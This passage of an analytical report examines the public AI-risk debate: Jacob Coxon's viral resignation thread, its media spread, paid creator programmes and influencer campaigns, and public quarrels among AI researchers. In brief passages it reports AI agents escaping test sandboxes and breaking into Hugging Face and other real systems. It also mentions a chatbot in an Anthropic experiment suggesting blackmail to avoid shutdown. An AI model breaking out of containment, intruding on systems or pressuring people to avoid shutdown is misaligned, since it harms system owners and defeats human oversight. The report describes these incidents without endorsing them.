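Free Press Journal reported that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% if there was no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown. The newspaper attached the same condition to Hubinger's estimate, although his post contains no conditions.

Two more safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon, and Benton called his account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes both as Anthropic staff, but Benton had left in late August for METR, an organization that tests AI models. Hindustan Times indicates that he and Coxon had been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Benton's support was still informed, but it came from a former teammate who, like Coxon,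 had just quit.

### From X to television, and then to Amodei

The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about the resignation 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Over the following days, Coxon spoke to Axios, Fox News, WIRED, TIME, CNN and CBS. Someone created a Wikipedia article about him the day after his posts. According to Amuse on X, a senator cited the thread within 15 hours and a governor within 16. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon when inviting colleagues to a private briefing on the dangers of AI. In Britain, Lichtenberg reports, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

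Coxon's claims became less careful on television. His thread had mostly described what people in the labs believed. On CNN, according to Marcus's summary, he told Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. He told CBS that a sufficiently advanced intelligence "will be smart enough to kill us". These are predictions about AI itself, and three years of pretraining research qualify someone less to make them than to describe the mood at Anthropic.

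Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The two men agreed about the danger but not the remedy, as paddo shows by comparing their texts. Amodei began with recursive self-improvement and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, both of which Coxon had also raised. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary. Amodei also let Anthropic set its own pace, with outside evaluators invited to observe.

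Amodei had little to lose by agreeing with Coxon. According to paddo, he agreed in order to keep control. A kinder explanation is that he shares Coxon's fear but thinks a ban would fail.

Amodei's essay came after the thread, but he could well have been writing it already. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, had signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. On 6 September, two days before the thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a coordinated slowdown on his blog, according to *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, from the Polish radio station RMF24. The thread may have affected when Amodei published his essay and how many people noticed it.

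### What 170 million views means

The opening post got nearly 76 million views overnight, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. Axios counted more than 115 million on 9 September, and Forlini (2026) more than 150 million on the afternoon of the 10th. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* reported 164.8 million by about 13 September, and RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reported a little over 170 million on 25 September. About two thirds of the views therefore came within roughly a day. The post had almost stopped spreading by the end of the first week, while newspapers and broadcasters were still covering it.

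Journalists soon reported the number of views as the number of people reached. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) carried an Associated Press story saying that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, and Lichtenberg wrote of more than 100 million accounts. But one person can produce several views by scrolling past a post and later returning to read the replies. X has not published the average number of views per account, but if it were five, 170 million views would come from 34 million accounts.

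The view count also covers only the first post, in which Coxon mentioned superintelligence and gambling with lives but not extinction. The sentence about killing us all came two posts later. Some viewers of the first post will have seen that sentence in the news or in Hubinger's reply, but the count does not measure how many read on.

The view count also doesn't measure how many people agreed with the post. On 13 September the post had 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or about one like for every 214 views and one repost for every 1,030. Likes are a poor measure of opinion too, because people like posts they have doubts about and don't always react to posts they agree with.

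### Why did this resignation spread so far?

Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg reports that the post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". His warning got about a million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours. Coxon's 169 million views on 13 September were about 28 times Leike's total.

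An insider's standing can't explain that gap, because both earlier men were more senior than Coxon and had worked on safety. Coxon's writing may have helped, since it used short sentences about everyone's survival, while Leike criticized one company's priorities. Sharma posted a letter with footnotes and a plan to study poetry, which PC Gamer mocked in *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*.

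Coxon also gave up money. He told Axios that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own their shares, and that he had left after four. This made it harder to accuse him of promoting Anthropic for profit, although he still had equity in OpenAI. But the sacrifice can't explain the first burst of attention, because the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported the sacrifice as a scoop.

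The timing better fits the explanation that endorsements helped the thread spread. Hubinger replied 83 minutes after the first post, before most of the views, and paddo argues that agreement from people still inside the labs made this resignation different. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, in which people who have been hiding an opinion speak up once they see others doing so. But Hubinger and the others may have replied because the thread was already spreading fast, and X's ranking tends to boost posts that draw replies.

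Coxon told WIRED that the explanation was "a question of timing", as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports. He was thinking of recent cases in which AI systems had escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and investigators' reports on the attack came out in late August. In the week of the thread, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. On the day Coxon posted, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. People who might have laughed in 2024 at the idea of a powerful and uncontrollable AI had new reasons to take it seriously.

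Lichtenberg adds that the public turned against AI data centres in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was a good thing. This hostility may have made people more willing to hear bad news about AI companies. But people can oppose data centres over concerns such as higher electricity bills without fearing extinction.

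Luck also matters. In what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible as people hear it more often, which leads more people to repeat it. A small detail, such as the hour of posting or who shared it first, can start the process. With only one thread on this scale, nobody can separate luck from the other causes. A cascade can spread a false claim as easily as a true one, so the size of the response is not evidence that Coxon is right.

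Two earlier texts got attention without a resignation. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems that speed up their own development and, in one of its two endings, wipe out humanity. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay on X about how fast AI was improving, which was mostly a warning about jobs. Neither text is easy to rank by views. *AI 2027* is a long document on its own website, and opening it takes more effort than scrolling past a post. It was still influential 17 months later, when Coxon praised it to WIRED and said he might write similar commentary.

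### Who helped it along?

Three people in AI policy and forecasting quoted the thread within 15 minutes: Kokotajlo, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. On the *All-In* podcast, David Sacks pointed to this sequence and to the Journal's early exclusive. He believed the message reached the public through an existing advocacy network rather than because strangers were curious about it.

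He seems to be right about the first 15 minutes. Coxon told the Washington Post that he gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post. Giving a newspaper a story in advance is common, as paddo notes, and so is asking friends to share one. But ten friends and three campaigners don't account for 170 million views. The thread also drew comments from the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the commentators Alex Berenson and Krystal Ball, who come from quite different parts of American politics.

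Coxon's denial that he had outside help is harder to defend. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he replied, "Not at all." Two weeks later Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley, reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with him. It cited two people with direct knowledge and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview that same day. Neither Coxon nor the firm responded to its questions.

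The email dates from the day after the thread, so it doesn't contradict Coxon's statement to the Post that he had not worked with any organization to promote the announcement before posting it. It does fit badly with "Not at all". RedState, a conservative site, goes further than this evidence when it treats the email as proof that the "lone whistleblower" story was false. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that the firm's clients have included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who agree about very little, and that Pirate Wires did not dispute Coxon's claims about AI.

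### How long did he work at Anthropic?

Published accounts both overstated and understated how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. NDTV reported three years, which was his total across two companies. Critics gave figures that were too low. Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, put it at under two months and repeated a claim that a Democratic public relations operation was behind the thread. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, repeated a report of about six weeks, "or at most a few months".

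Coxon says he stayed four months, which fits his account that he left two months short of the six he needed for the shares. Even paddo, who corrected the claim that Coxon stayed three years, cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean he stayed ten weeks at most.

Marcus, who is no ally of Coxon, defended him on this. He suspected that some of the false figures came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile, and he found no real evidence that Coxon was a Democratic operative. He also called it absurd to describe Coxon as an entry-level employee, since he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Hindustan Times later reported that Coxon had studied mathematics at Cambridge and briefly traded energy before joining OpenAI in 2023.

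The correction spread unevenly. Three days after Axios reported that Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic, Tenbarge published the six-week figure, but by 25 September even RedState was using "roughly four months". The difference matters because Coxon could have learned less about the company in a shorter stay. It became less important after Hubinger, who still worked there, confirmed the main point.

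### Are extinction warnings a form of advertising?

Tenbarge, a journalist who covers online culture, objects to the warning itself. She thinks apocalyptic announcements are an established way for the AI industry to create hype and influence regulation, and that they terrify the public. When she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon on Instagram, anxious followers flooded her with messages. According to Hindustan Times, some AI boosters, at the opposite end of the debate, similarly suspect that the resignation is part of a plot to bring in rules that favour the biggest companies.

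Coxon had expected this, and wrote in the thread that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that, if anything, executives sounded more frightened in private than in the press. That is a good reply, because people using fear to sell a product would presumably express it in public. He also told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

The media scholar Michael Serazio argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning about AI could advertise it even if everyone who gives the warning is sincere, because an AI that could end civilization could surely also handle work email. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, so it helps them if investors believe that the technology is uniquely powerful.

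Marcus made the stronger claim that this had already happened. He liked the thread for revealing what people at the two companies think, and he agreed that they were guilty of hubris. But he thought that Coxon, like other doomers, had never properly explained how a superintelligence that wanted to harm people could kill them all. His main complaint was that ten years of doom talk had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, with investors adding billions after each new scare.

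Investment has grown alongside the warnings, but so have the models' abilities and the companies' revenues, which would attract investors without any talk of extinction. To show that the warnings work as advertising, someone would need evidence that companies raised more after prominent warnings than their products could explain. The companies' first reactions also don't look like those of firms enjoying free publicity. Anthropic sent CBS a statement about its strong safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Saying that a product might kill its users also seems an odd way to sell it to the public, even if investors respond differently. The warnings may well attract investors, but that has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

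### People who already have an audience

Coxon's account had almost no history, and Elon Musk said he could not recall a post from such an account getting a similar reception. Well-known people get attention much more easily. When Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced in May 2026 that he had joined Anthropic, his post drew nearly 3 million views within an hour (Fortune, 2026). That is about three times as many as Sharma's warning that the world was in peril drew in two days.

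Musk has more ways to direct attention than anyone else in the debate, because he owns X and journalists treat his posts as news. In July 2026 he wrote that he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic", having once called its model Claude "evil". NDTV included the post in its article about Coxon, under a heading about what Musk had to say, although the post was two months old and was about the quality of Anthropic's models.

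Yudkowsky's influence is easier to see in what other people write. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his bestseller with Nate Soares, was a year old when Coxon posted. Tom's Guide used the book's argument to explain the danger to readers who had just heard of the thread. Coxon had not spelled out his reasoning, so Marcus assumed it was similar to the book's and responded to the book. Coxon himself had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later mixed with rationalists in London. His seven posts got the attention, but he and the journalists explaining them relied on ideas from long books.

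Yann LeCun and Marc Andreessen have large followings too. Follower counts show how many accounts might see a post, but neither followers nor views measure how many people were persuaded. Andreessen has probably influenced the debate most visibly through his manifesto and by adding "e/acc" to his profile, a label other people could copy. Reporters can quote LeCun as a famous scientist on the sceptical side, which is one reason his disputes with other researchers attract so much notice. The owner of a large account can therefore affect the debate even on days when he posts nothing about AI risk, because other people are still using his words or answering him.

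### What changed besides the subject?

There is strong evidence that the thread set the topic. Politicians cited it within a day, broadcasters competed to book its author, and a writer at Tom's Guide got a text from her mother asking why a researcher would say such a thing.

A frightened message to a journalist shows that the subject reached someone, but only polls from before and after 8 September could show whether people's beliefs changed.

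The effect on policy is even harder to find. Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development, and the American government's framework for reviewing new models was still voluntary when paddo wrote. Sam Altman and Musk joined Amodei in calling for a slower pace, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a broad slowdown. Huang said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. China dismissed the American executives' worries as "fearmongering". Trump said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

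## Who pays for social media content about AI risk?

Jacob Coxon reached his audience with a free post, but nobody can count on a post spreading as his did. Organizations that want the public to keep hearing about AI pay people who already have followers, or train people who might attract some. Nonprofits worried about extinction sponsor videos and run residencies for creators. A political network with backers from the AI industry has paid lifestyle influencers to praise American AI and warn about China. The two sides want different things from lawmakers, but the influencers were not answering the nonprofits' videos, since their campaign was not mainly about extinction.

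### Residencies and sponsored videos

For about a decade, wealthy donors who feared an AI catastrophe spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants meant to make elite institutions take the danger seriously. In April 2026, the Washington Post reported that they were turning to the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the report, as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

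The Post's reporter visited the Frame Fellowship, which brought about a dozen experienced creators to the San Francisco Bay Area for eight weeks. During that time, 60% of what they published had to be about AI's effects on society. Videos about workplace automation counted toward that share, as did videos about catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly covers jobs on her TikTok account.

The advertisement for *The Frame Fellowship* promised flights, housing, meals, a stipend and help with production. One person who had won a place still asked the public, through the crowdfunding site Manifund, for money to cover travel, accommodation and living costs. According to the appeal, Manifund, the San Francisco workspace Mox and a group called Explainable present the fellowship, and their partners include ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

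Plz Don't Kill Us, a residency held in Berkeley in July 2026, had looser rules. Transformer's article *Plz Don’t Kill Us* reports that nearly 60 creators lived there rent-free for a month and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave the house. Videos could be about anything that wasn't carelessly misinformed or needlessly cruel. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paid part of the cost. Winsome Marketing's blog, a weak source for this, gives a fundraising goal of $800,000, with about 60% already raised from MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on catastrophic risks.

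The organizers tried hard to persuade the creators that they didn't have to mention AI. They hoped that some would become popular for other reasons and later want to talk about it. One organizer, a MIRI employee who goes by keltan, also thought the friendships could be useful, telling Transformer, "If we ever need to call on them, then we can." A follower who trusts a creator's make-up tips may therefore hear about extinction from her a year later, without knowing how she came to the subject. But the creator may also have been convinced by what she learned, which is what the organizers say they want.

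The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, gives grants to creators who stay at home. It plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form, and has funded 30 projects since starting the programme in 2025. In its call for applications, *Digital Media Accelerator*, the institute seeks people who can explain subjects such as misaligned goals, loss of control and the concentration of power in big technology companies.

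ControlAI buys sponsorships from established channels. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on the group's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. Green told the Post that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but that he wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions.

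### Five thousand dollars to talk about China

Leading the Future, which started in 2025, is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates. *The Influence Machine*, an article in a little-known newsletter, puts the super PAC's contributions and commitments at more than $140 million. Most of its known activity concerns elections, and its advertisements don't have to mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that one branch of the network spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and said that he supported investment in Texas technology to "defeat China".

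The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) said its purpose was to promote the industry's agenda in Congress, above all federal rules in place of state ones. Build American AI began paying influencers in spring 2026. The journalist Taylor Lorenz revealed the campaign in WIRED that May, after an agency called SM4 tried to recruit her for it. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, reproduced much of her article in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

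IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes two phases of the campaign. In the first, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines or getting organized. One of them, Uche Madson, told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI would create jobs. In the second, agencies offered sums such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China. Build American AI supplied sample lines in which a parent worries that China will get her children's data and take American jobs, then declares, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" Some influencers refused because they disliked the emphasis on China or didn't want to turn lifestyle videos into political ones.

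The agencies had first looked for women with left-leaning audiences, then for political commentators and men who post about lifestyle. That choice makes sense if the aim was to reach people who would distrust the same message from a technology investor or a Republican.

It is less clear whose money this was. The Tech Oversight Project blames three companies in its headline, and the Post also lists OpenAI among the backers of the industry's super PACs. OpenAI and the software company Palantir deny that they are behind the campaign. The Texas Tribune names individuals, including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Founders' donations are separate from their companies' donations, but a founder whose wealth depends on the company has much the same interest in how governments regulate it.

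Build American AI controlled the message more closely than the safety programmes did. It gave creators words to say, while Frame set a quota for content on a broad subject and Plz Don't Kill Us set no subject at all. But the looser rules did not produce much variety of opinion on extinction. Ronny Fernandez, who co-founded Plz Don't Kill Us, said he would encourage a fellow to make videos against taking the risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that argued this. The fellows had applied to live with people who fear extinction, many because they admired Fernandez's co-founder, the writer Aella. They then spent a month meeting the movement's best-known thinkers, so the programme probably didn't need to tell them what to say.

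The sums are hard to compare. Leading the Future's $140 million covers elections and all its other spending, and nobody has published how much of it reached influencers. The Future of Life Institute's $1.2 million a year is only for creators. The first figure is over a hundred times the second, but that ratio doesn't measure the difference between what the industry and the institute spend on influencers.

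### What do viewers have to be told?

According to an article quoted by the Tech Oversight Project, Madson and another influencer, Megan Linke, labeled their posts as advertising but did not say who was paying or that the posts belonged to a political campaign. A viewer could have taken Linke's video, in which she explained how AI keeps her organized, for an app advertisement. The Project itself describes the influencers' posts less precisely, as "undisclosed" advertisements.

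Two sets of American rules might apply to such posts, but neither fits them well. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, expects anyone who promotes a product in return for money, free travel or other benefits to say so clearly. The word "ad" is often enough for ordinary products because viewers can see whose product it is, but they can't tell who is behind a message about "American AI" in general. In 2023 the commission's staff sent warnings in a similar case, after dietitians and other influencers posted about the safety of the sweetener aspartame for a drinks industry association. The staff objected partly because labels such as "sponsored" didn't tell viewers who the sponsor was. By that reasoning, Madson and Linke should have named their sponsor. But it is doubtful how far rules written for commerce apply to opinions about national policy.

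Election law requires a sponsor's name mainly on paid advertisements that urge people to vote for or against a candidate. The Federal Election Commission's rules for online advertisements cover payments to a website or app, but don't clearly cover payments for a post on an influencer's own account. The sample lines about China also didn't name a candidate. A super PAC has to report its donors to the commission, but a nonprofit such as Build American AI can generally spend "dark money", meaning money from donors it doesn't name publicly.

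The same gap exists on the safety side. Green's episode was a paid sponsorship, so the expectation of disclosure applies fairly directly. It applies less clearly to a fellow who warns about superintelligence after a free month in Berkeley, because the fellow isn't selling a product or supporting a candidate. Neither the Post nor Transformer reports what the fellows told their viewers about the programmes. Viewers of both kinds of video would probably want to know about the funding, whatever the law requires, since people commonly trust a message less once they learn that someone paid for it. Creators could easily name the funder in one line.

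The reporting has conflicts of interest too. The Post disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. Transformer's publisher runs a programme that trains and pays journalists who cover AI, and the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the programme's donors. Transformer's article is still quite critical of the residency.

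### How many minutes does a dollar buy?

Donors on the safety side have tried to work out what they get for their money. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, took their model from GiveWell, an organization that estimates how much good different charities do per dollar. They multiplied a channel's viewing time by three judgements of quality:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

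They then divided the result by the videos' cost, including the value of unpaid work. Where a creator sent no data, they assumed that viewers watched a third of each video.

A random person in the world scores 1 for audience, and someone with more influence or more relevant talent scores higher. Abramovitch suggests a billion for an audience of just the American president. Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important idea across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a British YouTuber who has explained AI safety for about ten years. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the evaluator wants people to hear. Someone who favours a pause would give −1 to a video urging the fastest possible development, however accurate it was.

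For example, Abramovitch estimated that Miles's own channel had 31.6 million viewer minutes at a total cost of $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles an overall quality factor of 12, almost entirely for his audience, so each dollar bought about 380 quality-adjusted minutes. Miles replied with corrections, saying that his channel had 46 million viewer minutes and that videos he had made for another channel, Computerphile, had an estimated 97 million more. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants.

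| Figures used | Viewer minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | After quality factor of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 380 |
| Miles's minutes, first cost | 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 | 1,700 |
| Miles's minutes and grants | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,700 |

The best estimate probably lies between the extremes. Counting only grants treats years of Miles's own work as free, and counting the Computerphile videos leaves out what that channel spent on them. But when the estimates for the best-known person in the field span a fifteenfold range, donors can learn very little from small differences in the ranking.

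The quality factors can affect a score as much as the data. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips from interviews on TikTok, reported 4.15 million viewer minutes for work that Abramovitch valued at $26,000. That is 160 minutes per dollar, compared with 18 in the original table. Abramovitch and Chen had given the clips an overall quality of 0.1, which would reduce the 160 to 16. Trazzi proposed factors of 3 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for alignment, which multiply to about 1 and would leave his score at about 160.

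Miles got his high audience score partly because Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of him. But Abramovitch had met nearly all of the 50 around Mox or at a regular social evening, so their answers could show whom the San Francisco AI community watches but not who reaches people outside it.

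Even so, good channels compared well with the alternatives. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that they yielded 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, while promoting an existing video through YouTube advertisements yielded about 8 unadjusted minutes. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. The comparison somewhat favors the channels, because only their minutes are adjusted for quality.

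Chen and Abramovitch also had a stake in the result. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, the version for Manifund's newsletter, Chen says in the introduction that such videos are some of Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund may run a fellowship for creators. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* then advertised one for twenty people as "attention arbitrage", at roughly 120 viewer minutes per dollar. To their credit, Chen and Abramovitch published their method and invited people to change the weights, which is how the errors were found.

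The bigger problem is that minutes watched don't measure persuasion. A convinced viewer, a bored one and one who stays to the end in order to write a scathing comment all add the same number of minutes. Subscribers who already fear extinction probably watch longest and have the least left to change their minds about. Counting minutes also assumes that the hundredth minute is worth as much as the first. One commenter recalculated the ranking by views per dollar, and Trazzi's short clips, which had scored badly, came first by a wide margin. (A channel that maximizes minutes may also simply be good at pleasing software that ranks by watch time.)

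Some groups count what viewers do. Trazzi pointed to a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged people to write to their representatives and led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. That is one email for every 40 views, an impressive rate for a YouTube video. A much larger channel, Rational Animations, got fewer emails from a video it made with ControlAI. But people who send emails may have already agreed with the video, and counting emails or minutes watched can't show whether it persuaded anyone. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the beliefs of people assigned to watch the video with those of similar people who weren't.

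### Is the alarm manufactured?

David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" implies that paid campaigns created public distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed billionaires linked to effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When Plz Don't Kill Us opened for applications, Marc Andreessen similarly called the inner circle of AI doomerism a "Berkeley lifestyle grift" that ran on "unaccountable dark money".

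Both men are right that rich donors pay for some of this content. Rational Animations spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels that Abramovitch and Chen examined put together. Moskovitz's foundation supplied at least $2.8 million of it, and Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund about $400,000. But those grants are on record, so "unaccountable" is the wrong word. Andreessen's objection to training creators was also strange, because his investment firm had finished its own eight-week fellowship for them a couple of weeks earlier, as Transformer notes.

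Most of the creators Transformer asked were unbothered by the charge of astroturfing, which means passing off an organized campaign as spontaneous. One of them, Camden, said, "That does fit the technical definition." Another, Wyn, replied that artists have always needed somebody's money and succeed only if people connect with their work. He has a point, since a grant can't make millions of people finish a video. But his reply doesn't address secrecy, which can mislead viewers about why a performer chose her subject even if they connect with her work.

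The claim that these campaigns made the public dislike AI has weaker support. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. A safety group has no obvious reason to invent that result. If the videos had caused this dislike, extinction, their most distinctive subject, would probably rank higher.

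The funding doesn't always produce alarming content either. One of the biggest successes from Plz Don't Kill Us was a TikTok by the science communicator Avisha NessAiver, which drew more than 6 million views. He argued that people had exaggerated how much water data centres use. That argument was very useful to AI companies, even though MIRI had helped to pay for the house where he was staying.

Creators also have a financial reason to raise the alarm that doesn't depend on donors, because frightening videos can bring in more views and advertising money. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the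 video got 10 million views. Spartz had relied largely on his own savings and time to run the channel, and he earns money from advertisements on it.

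## What do hostile exchanges do to the people who watch them?

Researchers and officials have drawn large audiences to the AI debate by quarrelling in public. Most people who see these quarrels are "lurkers", who never reply. A hostile exchange may lead them to trust the speakers less, hold their own opinions more firmly, or stay out of the debate altogether.

A hostile post can contain an argument about AI, an accusation about an opponent's motives and an insult in a few lines. In April 2023, LeCun wrote in a post reproduced by DailyAI that people were "hyperventilating" about AI risk only because of a myth, the belief that humanity is doomed the minute someone turns on a superintelligent system. He called this "preposterously stupid". Without the insult, the post still contains his usual argument that AI will improve gradually. He also misstates what worried people believe, since some of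 them expect humanity to lose control gradually.

### LeCun, Ng and Hinton in October 2023

On 29 October, shortly before the British government was due to host an international summit on AI safety, the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, challenged LeCun on X. He asked for "arguments rather than acronyms" and wrote that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the case for extinction risk. LeCun replied that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying". He accused them of attempting regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve the companies they are supposed to control. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* quotes his warning, in the same reply, that "fearmongering campaigns" would leave a small number of companies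 in control of AI.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made a similar accusation in a newspaper interview. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), he said some large companies didn't want to compete with openly released models and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction".

Hinton answered on 31 October that Ng was calling the idea of extinction a "big-tech conspiracy", which didn't fit with Hinton having left Google so that he could speak freely. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research and protect their business. Hinton then sarcastically suggested open-sourcing nuclear weapons too, since the good guys would always have bigger ones.

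| | Argument | Accusation about motives | Insult or mockery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Leading scientists' arguments for the risk need an answer | The other side relies on lobbying | "Snark" |
| LeCun | Banning open research would leave a few companies in control | Three chief executives want regulatory capture | "Fearmongering" |
| Ng | Licensing AI would crush innovation | Large companies spread fear to avoid competition | Licensing is a "massively, colossally dumb idea" |
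| Hinton | Releasing powerful models openly is dangerous | None (he defends his own motives) | The joke about nuclear weapons |

(Ng's remark about licensing comes from the same interview, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported.)

Ng and LeCun had a good point about competition. A large company can afford lawyers and licence fees more easily than a start-up, so it might gain from strict rules even if its managers sincerely fear AI.

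Hinton's reply shows that at least one prominent person gave up a job at a big technology company to deliver the warning. It doesn't show what other companies' lobbyists were doing, and it answers a broader accusation than the one Ng made in writing. Ng wrote in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that he didn't doubt many worried people were sincere, but he listed others who could profit from fear, including individuals who gain attention and speaking fees, nonprofits that raise money and legislators who attract campaign contributions.

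That list would cast suspicion on almost anyone who talks about AI in public, including Ng. His evidence of harm was that some high school students had become apprehensive about AI after hearing that it might cause extinction. The students were taking courses from a company in which his investment firm had a stake. LeCun worked for Meta, which was releasing its models openly and would have lost from restrictions on open release. Such interests don't make either man wrong, nor do they make the people they accused wrong.

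LeCun also wrote on 31 October that at least one big technology company was releasing its models "and not lying about AI existential risk". VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* reports that he then added, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used." He thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried but wrong, and had an "unwarranted superiority complex". Anyone who saw only the first remark would reasonably have concluded that he was accusing his rivals of lying.

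Patient observers could find a real disagreement about policy and weigh both sides without knowing anyone's motives. On 1 November LeCun wrote that regulating products was fine, and necessary for something like driving assistance, but that he opposed regulating research and development, particularly through limits on computing power. Hinton was worried about companies' plans to train models with 100 times more computation than the best existing ones, under essentially no regulation.

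The exchange was much less informative about extinction. LeCun said he had made concrete proposals for controllable AI, but the posts about lobbying didn't explain them. Hinton's joke makes sense only if advanced models are as dangerous as weapons, which LeCun denied.

### Sacks and Clark in October 2025

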